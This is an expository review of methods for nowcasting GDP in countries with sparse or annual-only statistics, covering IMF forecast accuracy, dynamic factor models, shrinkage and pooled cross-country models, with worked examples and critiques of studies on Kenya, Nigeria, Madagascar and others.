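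Errors in forecasting household consumption contributed most to errors in nominal GDP growth, which includes inflation. In low-income countries, an extra point of error in consumption growth was associated with about half a point of error in GDP growth, compared with 0.3 points elsewhere. Informal trade and farming make consumption hard to measure in poor countries. But forecasters may also calculate consumption as whatever is left after estimating everything else, in which case errors in GDP would also cause errors in consumption.

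Eicher and colleagues suggest that larger shocks and lower data quality may explain the poor results for low-income countries, but they did not test either explanation.

In a 2021 draft, *The Accuracy of IMF Crises Nowcasts*, Eicher and Rollinson repeated the exercise with 602 programmes from 1992 to 2019. They argue that the earlier study wrongly excluded many programmes as outliers or errors. The main pattern held, with the IMF overestimating fast recoveries in low-income countries and underestimating slow ones. Nearly 250 forecasts for other countries showed neither problem.

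Neither study found that the IMF's crisis forecasts became more accurate when made later in the year, whereas errors in its regular forecasts fall sharply between spring and autumn. Perhaps little new information arrives during a crisis, or perhaps the economy changes so fast that new figures soon become outdated.

### When the official figure is also wrong

All these studies measure forecasts against official GDP, which is least reliable where statistics are weakest, so forecasts for those countries can look worse than they are. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average absolute error is 1.6 points. Random errors in published growth with a standard deviation of 1 point raise it to 1.8. This 0.2-point increase is almost half of the 0.44 points in Gatti and colleagues' main result, even though the forecasts are no further from true growth.

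The same noise could account for much of the gap that Celasun and colleagues found. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point to published growth raises an RMSE from 0.7 to 1.2, or from 1.8 to 2.1, which is close to the figures for poorer countries. Forecasters could therefore be equally good at predicting true growth in both groups. Weak statistics would still cause the gap, but by distorting measured growth rather than by making the forecasts worse.

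Weak statistics can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Celasun and colleagues measured actual growth using the figure in the IMF's database the following autumn. By that method, a forecast for 2024 would be compared with the figure available in October 2025, when at least 13 economies that publish only annual figures had not yet released one for 2024. For these economies, the "actual" figure was probably an IMF estimate, which IMF economists may have based on the same information as the forecast.

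The growth figure chosen as the outcome can matter a lot. Eicher and Rollinson compared official final growth figures with the estimates in the loan records that the earlier study had used as outcomes. Only 57 percent of the official figures were within 1 percent (presumably one percentage point) of those estimates.

### Changing the data and keeping the economy the same

Economists could measure the effect of missing data more cleanly by removing some data from a country with good statistics and checking how much worse a model forecasts. They could shorten the record, delete indicators or replace quarterly GDP with annual figures. The economy stays the same, so volatility can't explain the difference. None of the evaluations above did this, and such experiments seem to be rare. Economists have hidden a country's GDP from a model entirely, but this mainly tests whether data from other countries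 can replace it.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Deep Learning for Multi-Country GDP Prediction*. They pooled data from 21 of the world's largest economies, none of them low-income, to forecast quarterly GDP growth. They varied the period, the number of past quarters each model could use, and whether it received 20 economic indicators as well as past GDP growth. The table shows the RMSE of their linear regressions.

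| Period | Past quarters used | Training cases | Inputs with all indicators | RMSE, past GDP growth only | RMSE, with 20 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2019 | 8 | 592 | 168 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1995–2019 | 10 | 558 | 210 | 0.66 | 1.37 |
| 1995–2019 | 12 | 530 | 252 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| 2013–2019 | 8 | 202 | 168 | 0.65 | 5.90 |
| 2013–2019 | 10 | 170 | 210 | 0.61 | 3.90 |
| 2013–2019 | 12 | 143 | 252 | 0.67 | 1.68 |

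The model that used only past GDP growth lost no accuracy when trained on the shorter period, because it had few coefficients to estimate. The larger model, which added the indicators, had 168 inputs when it used eight past quarters, and cutting its training cases from 592 to 202 raised its RMSE from 0.88 to 5.90.

With 168 inputs, the formula for the error added by short samples predicts an RMSE 18 percent above the minimum for 592 cases and about two and a half times the minimum for 202 cases. The actual loss in the short sample was far larger, with an RMSE nine times that of the model that used only past GDP growth. One reason may be that quarters from the same country are not independent.

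The errors then fell from 5.90 to 1.68 as the number of inputs grew past the number of training cases. This resembles the double descent that Carriero and colleagues found in US data, but the larger model was never as accurate as the simple one.

With the extra indicators, 202 training cases and eight past quarters, an LSTM neural network had an RMSE of about 0.93, compared with 5.90 for linear regression. But linear regression using only past GDP growth was more accurate than the LSTM with indicators in all six combinations of period and number of past quarters. For these countries, a forecaster with little data would have lost less accuracy by choosing a small model than a flexible one.

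Xie and colleagues also tested models without past GDP, which is the situation of a forecaster who has indicators but no recent growth figures. With 20 indicators for the same quarter and data from 1995 to 2019, linear regression had an RMSE of 2.26 and a simple neural network had 1.31, while a forecast from past GDP growth alone had about 0.7. Part of this advantage would be automatic if the growth rates are year-on-year, because consecutive rates cover overlapping periods. But a forecaster in a country that publishes only annual GDP doesn't have recent quarterly growth rates.

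These comparisons are a rough guide at best. Xie and colleagues set out to compare types of model, not to measure how much accuracy forecasters lose when data are missing. They tested the models for 1995–2019 on two years of data and those for 2013–2019 on only one, so the two results are not strictly comparable. All the test years were before the pandemic. The forecasts in the table use only indicators from earlier quarters, so they give little indication of how much timely monthly figures would help.

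A better experiment would keep the same test years and change one thing at a time. An economist could forecast US growth from 2015 to 2025 with the full data, then with a 12-year record, then with three indicators, then with annual GDP published six months late. Repeating this for several countries would show which data gap reduces accuracy most. The experiment would not capture errors in GDP itself unless the economist also added noise to the US figures.

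## How can a model use a country's incomplete data?

Economists have methods for each of the main gaps in a poor country's statistics. Some methods convert monthly indicators or annual GDP to the frequency that a regression needs. Dynamic factor models can use series with missing values directly, and other methods stop a model with few observations from fitting noise. All these methods replace missing information with assumptions, so their accuracy depends on how well the assumptions fit the country.

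### Regressions on monthly indicators

To use a monthly indicator in a bridge equation, the forecaster first averages or adds up its three monthly values in each quarter. If some values aren't out yet, a smaller model predicts them, usually from the indicator's own past values, as Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues explain.

In the earlier example, GDP growth = 1 + 0.5 × growth in industrial output. Output grew by 4 percent in April and 2 percent in May, and the smaller model predicts 3 percent for June. The quarterly average is 3 percent, so the nowcast is 2.5 percent. If June's figure turns out to be −3 percent, the average falls to 1 percent and the nowcast to 1.5 percent.

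This approach suits countries with short GDP records, because the model for the missing months needs no GDP data. Kenya's monthly trade figures go back about 11 years further than its quarterly GDP, so a forecaster has more data for predicting next month's imports than for linking imports to GDP. A forecaster with many indicators can keep each equation small by fitting a separate one to each indicator and averaging the nowcasts. It is also possible to nowcast each component of GDP, such as consumption and exports, and add up the results.

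A simple average gives every month the same weight, though some months may be more informative. Mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regressions estimate the weights from the data. To limit the number of coefficients, the weights follow a curve with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂:

weight of month h = exp(θ₁h + θ₂h²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all months

Here h is 1 for the latest month, 2 for the month before, and so on. If θ₁ is −0.5 and θ₂ is 0, the weights for three months, starting with the latest, are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. An indicator that grew by 2, 4 and then 9 percent has a weighted average growth of 6.2 percent, compared with a simple average of 5 percent.

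MIDAS needs three parameters per indicator (θ₁, θ₂ and a slope), while an unrestricted regression needs one coefficient for each month of the indicator. The curve therefore reduces the number of parameters only when the equation covers more than three months. With ten indicators over 12 months, MIDAS reduces the number from 120 to 30, but 30 is still far too many for 40 quarters of GDP.

Bridge equations and similar regressions also make it hard to explain why a nowcast changed. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues point out that forecasters may need a separate set of coefficients for each pattern of missing months. When the pattern changes, the nowcast can move because of the new figures or the new coefficients.

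### Estimating quarterly GDP from annual figures

An annual-only economy has no quarterly GDP to put into these equations. Temporal disaggregation creates an estimated series by dividing each annual total into quarters with the help of an indicator. Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin published the classic regression method in 1971. They assumed that one equation holds in every period:

quarterly GDP = β × quarterly indicator + error

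Adding up the equation over four quarters gives the same equation in annual totals, so the forecaster can estimate β from annual data. The forecaster then applies β to each quarter's indicator and divides any remaining difference from the published annual figure among the quarters.

If β is 2 and the indicator is 10, 11, 13 and 12 over four quarters, the equation gives quarterly GDP of 20, 22, 26 and 24, or 92 for the year. If published annual GDP is 100, the forecaster has to distribute the remaining 8 across the quarters. Splitting it equally gives 22, 24, 28 and 26.

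Splitting the gap between a year's published total and the equation's estimate equally across quarters can cause false jumps at the turn of the year. If the published total is 8 above the estimate one year and 8 below it the next, the forecaster adds 2 to each quarter of the first year and subtracts 2 from each quarter of the second. GDP then seems to drop by 4 between the fourth quarter and the first, even if the indicator hasn't moved. To avoid this, the method can let errors persist from one quarter to the next, which spreads the adjustment more smoothly.

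The weakest assumption is that a relationship between annual totals holds within the year. Imports may peak before a holiday while farm output peaks months later, and a country with only annual accounts has no quarterly figures that would reveal the mistake. As with Bhutan's quarterly accounts, a model that uses the same indicator as the quarterly estimates will look more accurate than it is.

The method also helps less with the current year, which has no published total to divide. The forecaster can still apply β to the latest indicator, but this is a bridge equation fitted to only 20 or 30 annual observations. *Machine Learning-Based Estimation of Monthly GDP* (Jung, 2025) acknowledges a similar limit in estimating monthly GDP from quarterly figures.

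Jung fits machine-learning models to quarterly growth, applies them to each month's indicators, and then scales the three monthly estimates so that they add up to published quarterly growth. If the monthly estimates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 percent and published growth is 1.5 percent, the scaling factor is 1.5 and the monthly rates become 0.3, 0.45 and 0.75 percent. But the factor can become very large when the estimates add up to almost zero. If they are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 percent and published growth is 1 percent, the factor is 10 and the monthly rates become −4, 1 and 4 percent. Scaling the level of output avoids this because output is never close to zero.

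Jung tested the approach on China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, each with about 30 years of data, so the results give little indication of how it would work in a country with 20 annual figures.

### Dynamic factor models

In a recession, imports, electricity use and tax receipts often fall together. A dynamic factor model attributes such shared movements to a few unobserved factors, often only one, which represents the general state of the economy. The simplest version has two equations:

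indicator = loading × factor + movement specific to that indicator

factor this month = a × factor last month + new shock

The loading measures how strongly an indicator responds to the factor, and *a* measures how long booms and slumps last. Forecasters usually rescale each series first so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. GDP growth enters the model as another series, with a value only once a quarter or once a year.

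The model needs few parameters for the number of series it uses. With 11 indicators, GDP and one factor, it has 25 parameters, made up of 12 loadings, 12 variances for the specific movements, and the parameter a. Predicting each of the 12 series from last month's values of all 12 would take 144 slopes.

This simplification assumes that only the factors make the series move together, which is rarely quite true. A drought, for example, can reduce both tea exports and hydroelectric output without affecting the rest of the economy. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues write that small correlations of this kind cause no additional problems, and that most successful nowcasting applications have used a single factor. In their fuller version of the model, movements specific to one indicator can also persist from month to month.

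### How the Kalman filter handles gaps

Each month, the Kalman filter starts with a prior, its estimate of the factor before the new figures arrive, and combines it with those figures. It weights each piece of information by 1 divided by its variance, so more reliable information counts for more.

Suppose the prior for the factor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each indicator equals the factor plus noise with a variance of 1. The prior and each indicator then have a weight of 1. If two indicators both equal 2, the estimate is (0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33, with a variance of 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. If one is missing, the filter leaves it out, and the estimate is (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1, with a variance of 0.5. If both are missing, the estimate is the prior mean of 0, with a variance of 1.

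To turn this into a nowcast, suppose GDP growth equals 4 + 1.5 × the factor, plus noise with a variance of 1.

| Indicators available | Estimated factor | Variance | Nowcast of growth (percent) | Expected RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both reading 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 6.0 | 1.32 |
| One, reading 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.80 |

As indicators go missing, the nowcast moves towards average growth and the expected error rises. Even if the factor were known exactly, the RMSE would be 1, because part of GDP growth does not depend on the factor.

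The model then uses this estimate to form the next month's prior. If a is 0.8 and new shocks have a variance of 0.36, the two-indicator estimate gives a prior mean of 0.8 × 1.33 = 1.07 and a variance of 0.64 × 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.57. If only one indicator arrives that month and it reads 0, the estimate falls to 0.68, which is still above 0 because last month's strong figures continue to count, though less than before.

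Forecasters can also use the filter to explain each revision. After the first indicator reads 2, the estimated factor is 1, so the model's forecast for the second indicator is also 1. The actual reading is 2, which is a surprise of 1. The filter gives this surprise a weight of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.33, which raises the estimate from 1 to 1.33. A reading that matched the forecast would leave the estimate unchanged. Economists call the surprise "news", and tracing revisions to it is the main advantage of factor models over bridge equations for explaining why a nowcast changed.

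### Fitting the model to incomplete records

The filter needs the loadings and variances, which researchers have to estimate from the same incomplete data. In the 2008 model of Giannone, Reichlin and Small, the most recent uneven figures could update the factor but not the model's parameters. Other economists later showed that maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, works for large datasets, but their procedure could not directly handle mixed frequencies or missing values.

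In 2014 Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno adapted it to datasets with any pattern of gaps. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current guess for the parameters, a version of the Kalman filter that also uses later months estimates the factor and its variance in every month.
2. Given those estimates, the method calculates new parameters, using only the months in which each series has a value.

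Statisticians call this the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. The two steps repeat until the parameters settle.

In the one-factor case without persistent specific movements, the new loading for an indicator is:

loading = sum of (indicator × estimated factor) ÷ sum of (estimated factor² + its variance)

Both sums skip the months in which the indicator is missing. Suppose the indicator is 2 in a month when the estimated factor is 1.33 with a variance of 0.33, and 1 in a month when the estimate is 0.5 with a variance of 0.5. The loading is 3.17 ÷ 2.86 = 1.11. Leaving out the variances would give 1.56, because it would treat uncertain estimates of the factor as exact.

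The model can therefore include a series with a short history without shortening the record for the others. The short series adds no information about the years before it began, and its loading is less certain because it is estimated from fewer months. The method assumes that data are missing at random, so it can't correct for gaps like Venezuela's.

Methods for handling incomplete data help little when the data are complete. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of Singapore, uses a simpler factor model because all its data series are quarterly.

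### The model for Kenya

Danov and colleagues fitted their dynamic factor model for Kenya following Bańbura and Modugno. The model combines quarterly GDP growth with 11 monthly indicators that start at different times, from the money supply in 1995 to a survey of purchasing managers in 2014. A regression that needed all 11 indicators would have to start in 2014 and could use only 47 of the 67 quarters of GDP data, while the factor model can use all 67.

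The nowcasting model for Kenya has two factors, according to an article on VoxDev. Danov and colleagues report that its forecasts are competitive with those of Kenya's central bank and the IMF, which combine models with judgement. In 2024 and 2025, the figures that changed the nowcast most were for electricity and vehicle production, mobile payments, and trade in goods.

The earliest indicator, the purchasing managers' survey, was the least useful. It comes out five days after the month ends, but its correlation with GDP growth is −0.01 and it shares no variation with the other series. Imports have a correlation of 0.36 with growth and share 62 percent of their variation with the other series, but the data take 41 days to appear.

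The common factors account for only 37 percent of the variation in Kenya's GDP growth between 2010 and 2021. Even if forecasters knew the factors exactly, their RMSE would be only about 20 percent lower than if they forecast average growth every quarter (the square root of the unexplained share, 0.63, is 0.79). The model can do better only if the part of growth that the factors don't explain is predictable from its own past. Danov and colleagues suggest that several factors could describe low-income countries better, but each additional factor adds more loadings to estimate.

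### Shrinkage and prior beliefs

A forecaster who prefers an ordinary regression can limit the damage from a short record by shrinking the coefficients. Ridge regression and the lasso, two common methods, both minimize the sum of squared errors plus a penalty:

- ridge penalty = λ × the sum of squared coefficients
- lasso penalty = λ × the sum of the coefficients' absolute values

The forecaster chooses λ, and a larger λ shrinks the coefficients more. Suppose 40 observations give a least squares coefficient of 0.5 for an indicator that has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other indicators. With λ = 10, ridge regression shrinks it to 0.5 × 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.4. With 120 observations, the same penalty would shrink the same coefficient only to 0.46, so the penalty has less effect as data accumulate.

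The lasso shrinks each coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount, here λ ÷ (2 × 40). With λ = 16, that amount is 0.2, so a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and one of 0.15 becomes 0, which removes its indicator from the model. The lasso works best when only a few indicators matter, and ridge regression when many matter a little. Elastic net combines the two penalties.

These penalties imply that an indicator's effect is probably close to zero. Bayesian methods let the forecaster start from a different belief, called a prior. Suppose economic theory suggests that each point of export growth adds 0.4 points to GDP growth, and the forecaster gives this guess a variance of 0.04. Ten years of data give an estimate of −0.2 with a variance of 0.09. Averaging the two, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance, gives 0.22, a positive effect, as the theory suggests.

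The prior has the most influence where data are scarcest, so a bad prior also does the most harm there. If exports actually reduce measured growth in this country, perhaps because mining draws workers away from farms, the prior will keep the model's estimates from showing this effect for years.

### Filling gaps and averaging forecasts

Many machine-learning methods can't use a series with gaps, so forecasters fill the gaps first. In the Kalman filter example, suppose the second indicator is missing and the forecaster replaces it with its average of 0. The estimated factor becomes (0 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67, when it should be 1. Filling the gap with the model's own forecast of 1 gives the right estimate, (0 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1. But in both cases the calculated variance is 0.33 when the true figure is at least 0.5, because the calculation treats the filled-in value as an observation.

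Interpolation fills a gap by drawing a line between the values on either side, so it can't fill gaps at the end of a series, where forecasters most need help. In a test on past data, it can also give the model information that wasn't available at the time, because the filled-in values depend on later ones.

Averaging several models' forecasts reduces the errors they don't share. If two forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are unrelated, the average has a variance of 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 is more realistic for models that use the same data. In that case the variance is 0.9, and the root mean squared error falls only from 1 to 0.95. Adding thousands more such models would lower it no further than 0.89.

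Combining models' forecasts with equal weights requires no estimation of the weights. Weights based on past accuracy can produce better forecasts, but when the record is short, they mostly favor models that were accurate by luck.

### The IMF's models for sub-Saharan Africa

In their study of sub-Saharan Africa, Barhoumi and colleagues chose predictors for each country using judgement and statistical analysis, then fitted more than 30 types of model to the first 85 to 95 percent of its record. They tested the models on the remaining quarters, picked the one with the lowest RMSE, and refitted it to the whole record to produce nowcasts.

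| Model | RMSE for Nigeria | RMSE for Botswana |
|---|---|---|
| Winning model | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Growth predicted from its last value (AR(1)) | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Random walk | 4.6 | 13.4 |
| Least squares | 8.3 | 9.9 |

In Nigeria, boosted trees performed best. These are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. In Botswana, the best model was a support vector machine, which ignores small errors and penalizes large coefficients.

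The winning models' RMSEs probably understate their true errors, because the same quarters were used to choose the winners and to score them. Nigeria's test covered only about four quarters. The winner's RMSE there was half the random walk's, but over so few quarters the best of 30 equally good models could score that well by luck.

The random walk was also at a disadvantage because its forecasts used GDP only from the training period, while the winning models could use indicators from the test quarters. It therefore repeated the same growth rate throughout the test. Suppose growth was −6 percent in the last training quarter and −4, 0, 1 and 5 percent in the next four. A random walk that keeps predicting −6 percent has an RMSE of 7.2, while one that uses each new GDP figure has an RMSE of 3.0.

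Barhoumi and colleagues also tuned each model by dividing the training data into three random groups and predicting each group from the other two. A model could therefore learn from 2018 data to predict 2017. Year-on-year growth rates in neighbouring quarters share much of their data, so the random grouping probably favoured models that were too flexible.

Least squares with fewer predictors was one of the two runners-up for Nigeria, while plain least squares did worse than every benchmark. Dropping predictors therefore seems to account for much of the improvement. The benefit of the more complicated relationships that trees can fit is less clear.

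The forecasts for individual quarters are more encouraging. The model for Nigeria predicted growth of about 4 percent for the third quarter of 2021, and the statistics office later published 4.0 percent. For the second quarter of 2020, with GDP data only up to the first quarter, the model for Botswana predicted −19 percent, and the actual figure was −24 percent. The model predicted the collapse partly because it used GDP in India and the United States, which buy Botswana's diamonds, but its error of 5 percentage points was about twice its test RMSE.

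### Madagascar and the Bahamas

Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana averaged the GDP forecasts of eight machine-learning models for Madagascar. They trained the models on data up to 2018 and tested them on 2019 to 2022. The combined forecast missed the level of GDP by 2.8 percent on average, compared with 5.7 percent for a model that used only past GDP and 3.2 percent for the better of two least squares models. If the previous year's GDP is known, a 2.8 percent error in the level means an error of nearly 3 percentage points in annual growth, which is still large.

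The improvement over least squares is small, and the test probably exaggerates it because each model's weight in the average depended on its accuracy in the same test quarters. The random forest overfitted badly, with an average error of 1.1 percent on the training data and 5.3 percent in the test.

Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana attribute the better least squares result to "robust scaling", which subtracts each series' median and divides by its spread. Scaling can't be the reason, because least squares gives the same forecasts whatever the units of its predictors. The other least squares model's error of 6.6 percent probably comes from its use of logarithms.

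For the Bahamas, Saboin and colleagues started with more than 350 data series. They combined 197 sets of variables and settings with 11 types of model, which gave 1,858 nowcasts for each quarter at each of five stages of data availability. They then dropped every model with a root mean square error (RMSE) above the median and weighted the rest by accuracy. The remaining models had an average RMSE of 0.72 over nine test quarters, compared with 1.01 using 17 indicators chosen by experts.

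That comparison is unfair to the experts because the 1.01 is an average across all ten types of model, while the 0.72 excludes the worse half. The ten RMSEs for the experts' indicators range from 0.54 to 1.77, and the better five average 0.67. Saboin and colleagues applied their filter separately at each stage, so this comparison is inexact, but it suggests that choosing a suitable model mattered more than searching through hundreds of variables.

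Saboin and colleagues filled gaps with each series' average, and some of their linear models became less accurate as more figures arrived. This is probably because the averages had kept forecasts close to average growth, and the poorly estimated coefficients had more effect once real figures replaced them. Dynamic factor models and LSTM neural networks were the most reliable across settings.

### Comparing methods on short records

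Economists can avoid having only a few test quarters by simulating as many artificial economies as they need. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn created 500 economies with 120 monthly indicators for each length of record. Five hidden factors drove both GDP and the indicators, and three others affected only the indicators. The models trained on 70 percent of each record and forecast the rest, so a record of 40 quarters left 28 for training. The table covers the simulations in which GDP depended linearly on the factors that drove it. It gives each model's RMSE divided by that of a forecast from the last value of growth.

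| Model | 40 quarters | 120 quarters | 200 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass regression filter | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Elastic net | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Lasso | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| MIDAS | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Bridge equation | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Dynamic factor model | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The three-pass regression filter measures how closely each indicator has moved with GDP, uses this to build a single factor, and predicts GDP from that factor. It did best on short records, but shrinkage did better once the record reached 120 quarters. When the simulated economies had complicated interactions, even the best model beat the simple forecast by only 4 percent with 40 quarters of data.

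The dynamic factor model did badly in this simulation, which hardly tested its strengths. A factor model captures whatever moves the indicators most, which here included three factors unrelated to GDP. The indicators also had no gaps, so the model's ability to use incomplete series did not help.

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn then tested the models on six countries from 2018 to early 2024. Bridge equations or dynamic factor models were the most accurate in four of them, and shrinkage methods were the most accurate in Türkiye and Mauritius. Mauritius is the closest to a data-poor country, with 13 indicators and only 15 quarters of complete data before the test began. Bridge equations, the three-pass filter, the lasso and elastic net had RMSEs of about 6 percentage points there, compared with about 8 for a benchmark based only on past GDP. MIDAS had an RMSE of 23 points, probably because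 it had too many parameters for so short a record.

These results also call for caution. The traditional models used variables chosen to minimize RMSE. If that RMSE was calculated on the test quarters, the traditional models had an advantage over the machine-learning ones. The pandemic results are also inconsistent with those for the whole test. The bridge equation for Mauritius has an RMSE of 0.06 over the whole test but 0.13 over the 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022. Those 12 quarters alone would have more total squared error than the whole test, so the two figures can't describe the same forecasts.

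The six-country test also avoided most of the difficulties of incomplete data. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn dropped indicators with short histories or long gaps and assumed that all the others were available by the end of each quarter. A forecaster in a poor country who dropped such indicators might have none left.

All the national models tested here used quarterly GDP. For annual-only economies, Akbal and Giannone estimate the missing quarters from other countries' data.

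## Can data from other countries replace missing national data?

A national nowcasting model needs past quarterly GDP data to be fitted, which countries that publish only annual GDP don't have. Two IMF papers instead use data from countries that publish quarterly figures. One estimates how indicators relate to growth in those countries and applies the same relationship to the indicators of a country without quarterly GDP. The other uses those countries' growth rates directly, because economies that trade with each other tend to speed up and slow down together.

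### One relationship for 127 economies

Akbal, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Nowcasting for Countries Whose Quarterly GDPs are Unavailable*, assumed that a single formula f links indicators to growth everywhere:

growth in a country and quarter = f(that country's indicators in that quarter) + error

They estimated f from 6,507 quarterly growth rates for 127 economies between 2009 and 2022, then applied it to the indicators of 73 other economies for which they had no quarterly growth rates. Their main method was a fast version of boosted trees, the method that did best for Nigeria in the earlier IMF study. A single country's record averages about 51 quarters, which would be very short for such a flexible method.

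The hard part was finding indicators that enough countries have. Akbal and colleagues collected 117, of which 76 came from newer sources such as web searches and satellite images. Only 22 existed for every economy in every quarter:

- six world commodity prices
- US two-year bond yields and a measure of US stock market volatility
- 14 indexes of Google searches around the world

To use whatever other data a country had, they fitted 78 versions of the model, each with different inputs, and averaged the nowcasts from every version that the country's data allowed. Suppose one version uses three indicators and gives 5 percent, another uses two of them and gives 4 percent, and a third uses only one and gives 3 percent. A country with all three indicators gets the average, 4 percent, while a country with only the indicator used in the third version gets 3 percent.

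Akbal and colleagues tried two simpler ways of handling the gaps, and both produced poor forecasts. The first used boosted trees, which can send every missing value down one branch. This treats a gap as a sign of high or low growth, when often the figure is just late. The second filled the gaps with estimates from other indicators, which added noise.

### Hiding a country's GDP

Akbal and colleagues tested the model by removing one African country's GDP from the data, fitting the model to the other economies and comparing its nowcasts with the country's published growth from early 2019 to the third quarter of 2022. They did this for 15 countries, eight of which are in the table. The random walk's RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by Theil's U.

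| Country | Model's RMSE | Random walk's RMSE | Theil's U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 1.8 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| South Africa | 3.3 | 8.8 | 0.38 |
| Kenya | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| Botswana | 9.0 | 15.4 | 0.58 |
| Nigeria | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| Seychelles | 11.3 | 13.0 | 0.87 |
| Angola | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.20 |
| Tanzania | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.31 |

Theil's U was below 0.75 for nine of the 15 countries and below 0.5 for five. The median RMSE was 3.8 points, so errors were often large even where Theil's U was low.

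Tanzania's U is so high because its published growth barely changed from quarter to quarter, so the random walk was off by only about 1 point. The model's nowcasts were on average 2.5 points too low, probably because it predicted a pandemic slump like the ones in other countries. The test can't show whether Tanzania's economy was really so steady or its official figures missed a slump.

Elsewhere, the random walk was easy to beat during the pandemic because it missed both the collapse and the rebound. If year-on-year growth goes from 5 percent to −7, −1, 2 and 10 percent, even a constant forecast of 3 percent has a U of 0.81.

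The test also gave the model growth figures from other countries that a forecaster nowcasting the latest quarter would mostly lack. When Akbal and colleagues hid Uganda's GDP, they left in the growth of the other economies for the same quarters, including the second quarter of 2020. Boosted trees can identify a quarter by its commodity prices and stock market volatility, so the model could predict a slump in Uganda because other countries had one.

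The other test removed this advantage by hiding the most recent quarters for every country. The model fitted to all 127 economies was then less accurate than the random walk in each of three test periods. A model fitted to 25 African countries and tested only on them was more accurate.

| Test period | RMSE, all economies | Theil's U, all economies | RMSE, African countries | Theil's U, African countries |
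|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Q1 to 2022 Q3 | 9.8 | 1.07 | 7.5 | 0.89 |
| 2020 Q4 to 2022 Q3 | 8.5 | 1.04 | 5.6 | 0.79 |
| 2021 Q3 to 2022 Q3 | 7.3 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 0.65 |

African growth was slightly easier to predict in the last period, when the random walk's RMSE was 5.0 there and 5.6 worldwide. This difference is too small to explain why the model's error was less than half as large, so fitting the model to more similar countries probably helped.

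The evidence for a regional model is weaker when one country at a time is held out. The African model's RMSE was lower than the global model's in seven of the 15 countries, higher in seven and the same in Namibia. The African model was more accurate for the oil exporters Angola, Cameroon, Ghana and Nigeria, and less accurate for South Africa, Mauritius and Botswana. A similar economic structure may matter more than being on the same continent, though 15 countries are too few to be sure.

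### Countries that never publish quarterly figures

For the economies without quarterly GDP data, Akbal and colleagues combined each year's quarterly nowcasts into an annual growth rate and compared it with the official one. Across 1,017 annual growth rates, the root mean squared error was 6.64 percentage points and Theil's U was 0.67.

If growth varied independently from year to year around a fixed average, a forecaster who always predicted that average would have a U of 0.71, because the random walk's error includes two years' fluctuations. The pooled model's U of 0.67 is only slightly better. It would be a stronger result if fast growth tended to last, since the random walk would then be harder to beat. The pooled model was also at a disadvantage because it lacked each country's own average.

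The nowcasts were about 1 point too high on average. Akbal and colleagues suggest this could be because countries that publish quarterly GDP grow faster or more steadily than those that don't. Subtracting 1 point from every nowcast would lower the RMSE only to about 6.6, so most of the error comes from misses in both directions.

Models fitted to groups of similar economies varied widely in accuracy. For economies that depend on tourism, the RMSE was 4.4 points and U was 0.52, perhaps because foreign travel drives most of their growth. For fuel exporters, the RMSE was 11.7 points and the nowcasts were 2.6 points too high. Libya and South Sudan depend on oil and have no quarterly figures. Wars there have caused enormous swings in output that no foreign data would predict.

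Sierra Leone shows how a pooled model fails. Its economy grew by 14 percent in 2012 and 19 percent in 2013, after new iron ore production began. In 2015 it shrank by 23 percent, following an Ebola outbreak and a collapse in iron ore prices. The model's nowcasts for these three years were for growth of 3 to 4 percent. The model's RMSE for Sierra Leone was 8.57 percentage points, and these years account for almost all of the squared error.

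The model included commodity prices, but a new mine can raise output when prices are flat, and a price that closes a mine in one country may have little effect in another. A formula fitted to 127 economies gives roughly the average response, which was far too small for a poor country where a few iron mines produced much of the output.

Akbal and colleagues suggest that IMF economists use the pooled nowcast when a country's situation is fairly normal and rely on judgement when it isn't. This works for events such as a mine opening or an epidemic, which economists know about without GDP data, but less well for a slow fall in harvests or informal trade, which they might miss without better statistics.

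### Using other countries' growth rates

Akbal and Giannone used no monthly indicators. Their model covers 196 economies from 1995 to 2025 and explains GDP growth by factors that groups of countries share:

growth = a × global factor + b × regional factor + c × income-group factor + d × activity factor + movement specific to the country

The model has one global factor, seven regional factors, three factors for income groups and six for economic activities such as tourism, fuel exports and manufacturing. A country can belong to more than one activity group. The coefficients a to d measure how strongly the country responds to each factor. The argument for this approach is that economies with only annual accounts sent 96 percent of their exports in 2024 to countries with quarterly accounts.

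For countries that publish only annual growth, Akbal and Giannone treat the annual figure as the average of four unobserved year-on-year quarterly rates. They then use the Kalman filter to estimate those rates from the shared factors and the annual figure.

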